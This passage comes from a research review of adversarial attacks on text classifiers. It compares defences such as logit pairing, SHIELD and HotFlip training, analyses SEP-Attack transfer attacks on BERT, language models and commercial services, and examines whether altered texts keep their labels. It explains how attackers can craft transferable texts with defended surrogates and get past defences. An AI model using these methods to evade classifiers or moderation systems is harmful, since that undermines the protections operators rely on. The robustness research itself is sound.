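Pairing has done poorly on images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed it as a defence and reported record accuracy. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) then attacked a published model with up to 1,000 gradient steps instead of the default 20. The model's accuracy under attack was 0.6%, compared with the 27.9% claimed for the method. Pairing had made the loss change more erratically around each image, so the attack needed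 more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their figures came from different, unreleased models.

ATFL would not necessarily fail in the same way. The model that Engstrom and colleagues broke combined pairing with the ordinary loss, computed only on unaltered images. ATFL also penalises wrong answers on altered texts, which is the core of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues examined adversarial training without pairing and concluded that it did not depend on hidden gradients.

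Mosbach and colleagues tested a closer equivalent of ATFL, in which half of the training images were adversarial. The table shows accuracy (%) under a default attack and under their strongest attack, which used more steps and restarted from up to 10,000 random points. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Default attack, no pairing | Default attack, pairing | Strongest attack, no pairing | Strongest attack, pairing |
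|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.6 | 21.8 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.1 | 26.3 | 9.4 | 13.5 |

Pairing still added 1.7 to 4.1 points under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues do not know whether this small gain is real robustness or whether a stronger attack would remove it.

Pairing raised the text CNN's accuracy under PWWS by 11 points, which is doubtful because it is well above any gain in the image tests. But most of ATFL's protection does not depend on pairing. Adversarial training without pairing kept the CNN's accuracy at 75.0% or higher under all five attacks, while the undefended CNN fell as low as 30.0%. Even if pairing only interfered with the attacks' search and added no robustness, ATFL's CNN would probably still be much more robust than an undefended one.

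A simpler form of pairing does appear to have misled one text attack. Clean logit pairing trains a model to give similar scores to two unrelated, unaltered texts, without adversarial examples. This training raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 29.0% to 52.0%. But its accuracy was only 34.5% under IGA, and its 38.5% under GSA was slightly worse than the undefended model's 40.0%. The 23-point gain under PWWS largely disappeared under other attacks, so the PWWS result alone would overstate the defence's robustness.

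ATFL's good transfer results make it unlikely that the defence leaves the model as fragile as an undefended one and only hides the weakness. PWWS fooled the undefended CNN on 100 items. If PWWS texts crafted on it fooled a second undefended CNN 44.2% of the time, the CNN-to-CNN average in the earlier table of transfer rates, the second CNN would score about 66% on the altered texts. The CNN with ATFL scored 88.5%.

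The transfer results cannot show that ATFL would survive a better direct attack. The augmented CNN scored almost as well on the same transferred texts, at 86.5%, but a direct PWWS attack reduced its score to 52.0%. ATFL could have a similar weakness that current attacks don't find.

Researchers could look for a successful attack by checking every version of a short text. A news item with six replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5⁶, or 15,625, versions, including the original, which is few enough to run through a small CNN. For longer texts, they could let the search keep replacements that bring no immediate benefit, or craft the texts on a model with the same adversarial training but no pairing.

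### Crafting texts on a defended surrogate

Attackers who know which defence an operator uses can apply it to their own surrogate. If the defence is augmentation, they would train a CNN, run PWWS on it, retrain it on the resulting texts and attack the retrained model. The new texts would exploit weaknesses that remain after augmentation, and the operator's model probably shares some of them.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. If the augmented CNN had the same clean accuracy on the sample as the undefended one (87.5%), direct PWWS fooled it on about 71 items. If 44.2% of those texts also fooled a second augmented CNN, that model would make 31 more mistakes, and its accuracy would be about 72% instead of the 86.5% in the published test. This estimate assumes that attacks transfer between two augmented models as often as between two undefended ones, which nobody has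 measured.

A defended surrogate would be less useful against the other defences, because PWWS rarely succeeds on it. Direct PWWS fooled the CNN on 14 texts with SEM, three with IBP and two with ATFL. At the same transfer rate, the 14 SEM texts would lower a second SEM model's accuracy to about 84%. The two ATFL texts are too few to measure transfer. If pairing does mislead attacks, it would also mislead them on the surrogate, so an attacker would do better to train the surrogate without it.

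An image study, *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), suggests that defended surrogates can produce much stronger transfer attacks than undefended ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 networks and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small networks to alter 2,000 photographs, then submitted the altered photographs to eight larger target networks. They used both the standard and the adversarially trained version of each network. The table shows the targets' average accuracy (%).

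| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.09 | 32.88 |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |

Testing the defended targets only with attacks from standard surrogates would give an accuracy of 48%, but an attacker using adversarially trained surrogates could reduce it to 13%. Against standard targets, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy only about six points more than attacks from standard surrogates did.

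Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. In a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while a standard network relied more on feather texture and background. Changes that disrupt the bird's main features should affect any model that uses them. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on inspecting selected images. Also, the attack could change each pixel by eight times as much as the attack used in training. This helps to explain why accuracy fell so low, but not why the surrogates differed, because the limit was the same for both.

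No comparable experiment on text appears to exist, and the effect may be weaker on text than on images. The image attack could fool the defended surrogates by making larger changes than they were trained on, while PWWS in these experiments could use only near-synonyms from the same kind of list as the defence. An attacker with a broader list would fool a defended surrogate more often and so have more texts to transfer. A fair text version of the image study would therefore use that broader list to craft texts on defended and undefended surrogates, then test both sets on a separately trained model with the same defence.

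## How do defences hold up against the strongest transfer attacks?

Wang and colleagues crafted each transferred text in their experiments on a single undefended network. SEP-Attack, which Liu and colleagues presented in April 2026, crafts its texts on four surrogate models at once and makes its targets misclassify texts far more often than earlier transfer attacks on text did. When the target is BERT, the surrogates are an LSTM, a CNN and two relatives of BERT (RoBERTa and ALBERT).

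The attacker cannot know which surrogate is most like the target, so the attack combines the surrogates' scores using several sets of weights. It also favours texts that still fool the surrogates after slight further changes. A text that stops fooling them after one more change probably exploits a quirk of those particular networks, which the target may not share. The attacker gets ten tries per text and needs only one to succeed.

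The attack's method of choosing weights and its preference for stable texts seem to explain only a little of its strength. On AG News, its success rate against BERT fell from 58.8% to 57.3% with randomly chosen weights, and to 58.4% without the preference for stable texts. With 500 test texts, either difference could be due to chance. The mix of surrogates, the search for replacements and the ten tries probably matter more.

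SEP-Attack also beat direct attacks limited to 100 queries per text. It fooled undefended BERT on 58.8% of AG News items and 99.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 40.5% and 45.4% for the best direct attack. An operator who caps queries may therefore face a greater threat from transferred texts than from direct attacks.

### Two defences under two attacks

Liu and colleagues tested two defended versions of BERT. They trained one on adversarial examples from HotFlip, an older attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its edits. They protected the other with SHIELD, a defence designed to confuse attackers who query the target. They compared SEP-Attack with an earlier attack from Kwon and Lee's *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (2023). The earlier attack runs TextFooler against a group of surrogates and sends the results to the target.

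The table shows each model's clean accuracy and the success rates of the two attacks (%). Both attacks had ten tries per text.

| Version of BERT | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, 2023 attack | AG News, SEP-Attack | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, 2023 attack | IMDB, SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0 | 12.7 | 58.8 | 90.9 | 37.4 | 99.1 |
| HotFlip training | 91.6 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 89.6 | 21.7 | 85.4 |
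| SHIELD | 88.0 | 7.5 | 47.1 | 88.0 | 30.5 | 97.9 |

On AG News, which defence looks better depends on the attack. Under the 2023 attack, SHIELD looks better and HotFlip training looks useless. Under SEP-Attack, HotFlip training lowers the attacker's success rate by 25.5 points, while SHIELD lowers it by only 11.7. The gap between the defences is too large to be chance under either attack.

The choice of attack could also change an operator's decision. If the clean accuracies hold for the 500 test texts, the 2023 attack leaves all three models with 78% to 82% accuracy on AG News, so neither defence would seem worth its loss of clean accuracy. SEP-Attack leaves undefended BERT at 38%, SHIELD at 47% and the HotFlip-trained model at 61%. By the break-even formula used earlier, HotFlip training then reduces total mistakes once attackers send about 6% of the texts, and SHIELD does so once they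 send about 38%.

On IMDB, results under both attacks favour HotFlip training, but the same calculation puts the HotFlip-trained model's accuracy at 70% under the 2023 attack and only 13% under SEP-Attack. This is partly because IMDB reviews are long. SEP-Attack is apparently allowed to change up to 15% of the words, which is about six in a typical news item but 32 in a 215-word review.

HotFlip training resembles the augmentation that did well in Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it too beat a more elaborate defence. But it prevented fewer than half of SEP-Attack's successes on AG News and hardly any on IMDB. Liu and colleagues did not test SEM, ATFL or IBP, so their results don't show how well those defences would work against attacks that use several surrogates at once.

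### Why SHIELD gave so little protection

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, start from the fact that most direct attacks assume that the target stays the same while they search. SHIELD breaks this assumption by replacing the last layer of a trained network with five small networks, called heads. Each head scores the labels separately. The defended model's raw scores are

ŷ = (α₁w₁ỹ₁ + α₂w₂ỹ₂ + … + α₅w₅ỹ₅) / 5,

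where ỹ is a head's raw scores, w is the weight that the model gives that head for this text, and α is a partly random number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the heads to rely on different features of the text. When the attacker changes a word, the weights change too, so a different head may dominate the answer.

In a hypothetical example, one head's confidence in the correct label falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when the attacker deletes an important word. If the model simultaneously switches to a head with a confidence of 0.88, the attacker sees a drop of only 0.02 and wrongly concludes that the word hardly matters.

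Le and colleagues tested SHIELD against 14 attacks, using four types of network and three datasets. It raised accuracy in 154 of the 168 combinations. On MR film reviews, for example, it raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler from below 10% to 26%. The defence adds only about 8% to BERT's parameter count, and the operator doesn't have to retrain the rest of the network.

SHIELD's shifting weights cannot mislead a transfer attacker, who searches on other models. SHIELD also leaves every earlier layer of BERT unchanged, so if a transferred text distorts the output of those layers, all five heads receive the same distorted input. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on weakening direct attacks rather than transfer attacks. SEP-Attack's success therefore doesn't contradict their claim, but it shows that an operator shouldn't rely on SHIELD against transferred texts.

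SHIELD did not reliably stop the direct attacks in the same experiment either. With 100 queries per AG News item, TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of texts against undefended BERT and 19.8% against SHIELD. The success rate of HQA-Attack, which uses only the target's labels, rose from 33.0% to 41.6%. These attacks made fewer queries than many in the original SHIELD tests, so SHIELD had less searching to disrupt.

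### Language models as targets

Liu and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models to classify SEP-Attack's texts, which were based on AG News items and Yelp customer reviews. The table shows the success rates (%).

| Target | AG News, 2023 attack | AG News, SEP-Attack | Yelp, 2023 attack | Yelp, SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 72.9 |
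| GPT-3.5 | 12.8 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 64.4 |

The Yelp results are harder to dismiss than those on AG News because all three models could do the task well, labelling at least 93% of the unaltered Yelp reviews correctly. But all three are old, so the experiment cannot show how a current model would do.

SEP-Attack also fooled two commercial sentiment services, succeeding on 64.1% of Yelp reviews with Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% with Google Cloud. The test used only 100 reviews, but it was more realistic than most transfer experiments on text because the attackers had no part in building either service or choosing its training data.

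### Do the altered texts keep their label?

All these success rates assume that the altered texts kept their original labels. Liu and colleagues report no human check of this, and some of their printed examples are doubtful. In one film review, SEP-Attack changed an "engaging" story to an "implicate" one and "good performances" to "adequate performances". In a restaurant review, "great" Vietnamese soup became "whopping". The news examples are less doubtful. In one item about jobs in Britain, "organisation" became "organisms", but a reader would still recognise it as business news.

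Morris, Lifland and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2020, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people whether an attack's changes had preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GA's averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

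Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search under stricter rules. They required replacement words and whole sentences to be much closer in meaning to the originals, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on BERT fell sharply.

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's own rules (%) | Success with stricter rules (%) |
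|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 |

On two further datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. The limit on how far a replacement word could be from the original mattered most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

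Loose rules about replacements can also make an attack's search method look better than it is. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GA's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, GA's search did slightly better. Comparing SEP-Attack with another method is likewise fair only if both are allowed the same replacements.

The stricter rules probably reject many valid adversarial examples too. A classifier only has to find the right label, and a text's meaning can change without changing its label. "A grates, lanky flick" is bad English and not quite what the reviewer wrote, but it is still negative. This may explain why people in earlier tests gave 92% to 93% of altered film reviews their original sentiment, even though the raters in Morris and colleagues' study did not agree that such changes preserved meaning.

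Whether a word swap changes the correct answer also depends on the task. Changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer" may not affect the topic of a news item, but it can easily give two questions different meanings. *AdvExpander* (2020), an attack paper, reports that when human readers judged whether the two questions in pairs altered by TextFooler asked the same thing, they gave the expected answer only 71.5% of the time.

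Valid adversarial examples exist in large numbers, however. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that people could fool classifiers by substituting words while preserving the meaning. The resulting texts were no more natural than those from the best algorithms and preserved sentiment no better, but they took far less computation to produce. A low success rate under strict automatic rules may therefore reflect a weak search within those rules rather than a shortage of valid examples.

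### Checked transfer attacks on current models

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) combines a transfer test with a check on labels. Its targets are decision models, a new kind of language model that answers a question about a text by choosing from a fixed set of options. The user supplies the question and options with each request, so one model can filter spam and classify film reviews without separate training. The best known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

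The team used Jev as the surrogate and altered each text with eight methods. Two change letters, two replace words, and four rewrite sentences or add distracting text. The team then sent the altered texts, without further changes, to five other decision models. An attack counts as a success if any altered version of a text fools the target.

To check the labels, Lan and colleagues gave each altered text to two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without showing them the correct answer. A successful attack passes the check only if both models still give the original label.

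The table shows attack success rates (%) on 50 short film reviews from SST-2 and 50 text messages from a spam dataset, before and after the check.

| Model | Reviews, unchecked | Reviews, checked | Spam, unchecked | Spam, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (surrogate) | 93.9 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| KEV | 70.2 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| AutoTrust | 75.5 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 16.3 |
| OpenJEV | 64.6 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 10.2 |
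| Bosun | 68.1 | 31.9 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6 | 38.8 | 27.1 | 16.7 |

On the film reviews, the check removed between half and three-quarters of the attack successes on the five transfer targets. OpenJEV appeared to fail on almost two reviews in three before the check, but on only one in six after it. The check removed a smaller share of the spam successes on most models, perhaps because a few edits rarely turn an advertisement into an honest message.

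These results come from questions that offered the labels as options, but Lan and colleagues also asked about each label in a separate yes-or-no question. On the film reviews, checked success on the transfer targets was between 18.4% and 46.8%, similar to before. On spam it was between 2.0% and 21.6%, and Bosun's rate fell from 43.9% to 10.6%. The same model can therefore look fragile or fairly robust depending on how the operator words the request.

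With about 50 texts per task, the margin of error on most of these rates is more than 10 points, so the order of the five models is uncertain. AutoTrust's model learned partly by copying Jev's answers, which should make Jev an unusually close surrogate for it. On both tasks, however, attacks had a lower checked success rate against AutoTrust's model than against three of the other four targets. The copying could still make the model more vulnerable, but a sample this small might not show it.

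The check can wrongly reject or wrongly accept an altered text. It rejects any text that either checking model misclassifies, even if every human reader would keep the original label, which removes some of the most transferable attacks from the count. It may also accept a text that people would find ambiguous. The checked figures are better estimates than the unchecked ones, but they are not a substitute for human labels.

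### How much of this comes from word substitution?

Many of the successful attacks that passed the check changed letters. Charmer, which inserts, deletes and replaces single characters, fooled Jev on 59.2% of the film reviews after checking. In one case, it changed "god awful" to "god aiful", which also fooled three of the five transfer targets. A spelling checker might undo such an edit before the text reaches the classifier.

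The word-substitution attacks did much worse. TextFooler fooled Jev on 30.6% of the reviews before checking and 12.2% after. SememePSO, which searches through combinations of related words, fooled it on 64.3% before checking and 13.3% after. On spam, the rates after checking were 2.1% for TextFooler and 8.2% for SememePSO. These figures are for direct attacks on Jev, and word substitutions would probably work less often on the other models.

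Lan and colleagues also ran two controls on Jev; the SEP-Attack experiments had no such controls. When they sent each unaltered text eight more times, a correct answer changed for 2.1% of the spam texts and none of the film reviews. When they paraphrased each text four times, without being guided by Jev's answers, they found checked errors on 1.0% of the reviews and none of the spam texts. The word attacks on the reviews therefore exposed weaknesses that ordinary rewording did not.

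A second benchmark from the autumn of 2026 gives similar rates. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked Jev on a wider range of questions, including support requests and content moderation. Language models reviewed the 822 synonym-substitution texts and rejected 251 because the correct answer had changed. The remaining 571 flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct answers. When the same texts were sent unchanged to eight open models, they flipped between 3.2% and 10.4% of those models' correct answers. Paraphrases of single sentences flipped between 5.3% and 13.6% on the same eight models.

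Hu and colleagues gave the attacker one synonym-substituted version per question, while SEP-Attack had ten candidates and Lan and colleagues counted the best of several methods. That alone could explain much of the difference in success rates. The tasks also differ, and the review in *JevAdvBench* was stricter with texts that fooled a model than with those that didn't. Even so, both benchmarks suggest that a single synonym attack rarely fools a current decision model once texts whose correct answer has changed are removed.

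### What these errors do to the verdict on a defence

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a DistilBERT spam filter against mild word substitutions, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase. The filter's confidence that the messages were spam mostly stayed high. The paper rightly warns that this doesn't show that such filters are robust in general, because the edits may have been too mild. The same test could hardly have shown whether adding a defence to that filter helped.

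Testing a defence on attacks similar to those it learned from creates the same problem. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a defence that keeps a dictionary of substitutions known to flip sentiment labels and reverses the most harmful ones in each incoming text. It did better than existing defences against three of four attacks. But the team filled the dictionary using a version of TextFooler, so an attack that favours the same substitutions is an easy test. SEP-Attack, which appeared four months later, would be a harder test.

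Attacks that aren't checked for changes in meaning make a classifier look less robust than it is, because some correct answers are counted as mistakes. If an attacker changes a review from positive to negative, a good classifier should change its answer too, but the attack is counted as a success. These false successes affect both defended and undefended models, so they also hide part of a defence's benefit.

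SEP-Attack's results on AG News show how large this effect could be. HotFlip training lowered the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 33.3%, a reduction of 43%. If 20 points of each figure came from texts whose label had really changed, the genuine success rates would be 38.8% and 13.3%, and the defence would have stopped 66% of the genuine attacks. Nobody has measured what share of SEP-Attack's successes really change the label, and it may be smaller on news topics than on film reviews.

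Testing defences without checking that attacks preserve the text's meaning can also favour the wrong one. A model that treats "good" and "adequate" as the same word will keep its original answer when an attacker swaps them, and this will count as robustness even if the swap has made a favourable review lukewarm. Defences that merge synonyms, such as SEM, are especially likely to benefit from this error.

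Transfer tests need less human checking than direct attacks, which produce a new set of altered texts for each defended model. Every target in a transfer test can receive the same texts, so readers need to label them only once. Researchers could then discard the texts whose label had changed and use the rest to test any number of defences.
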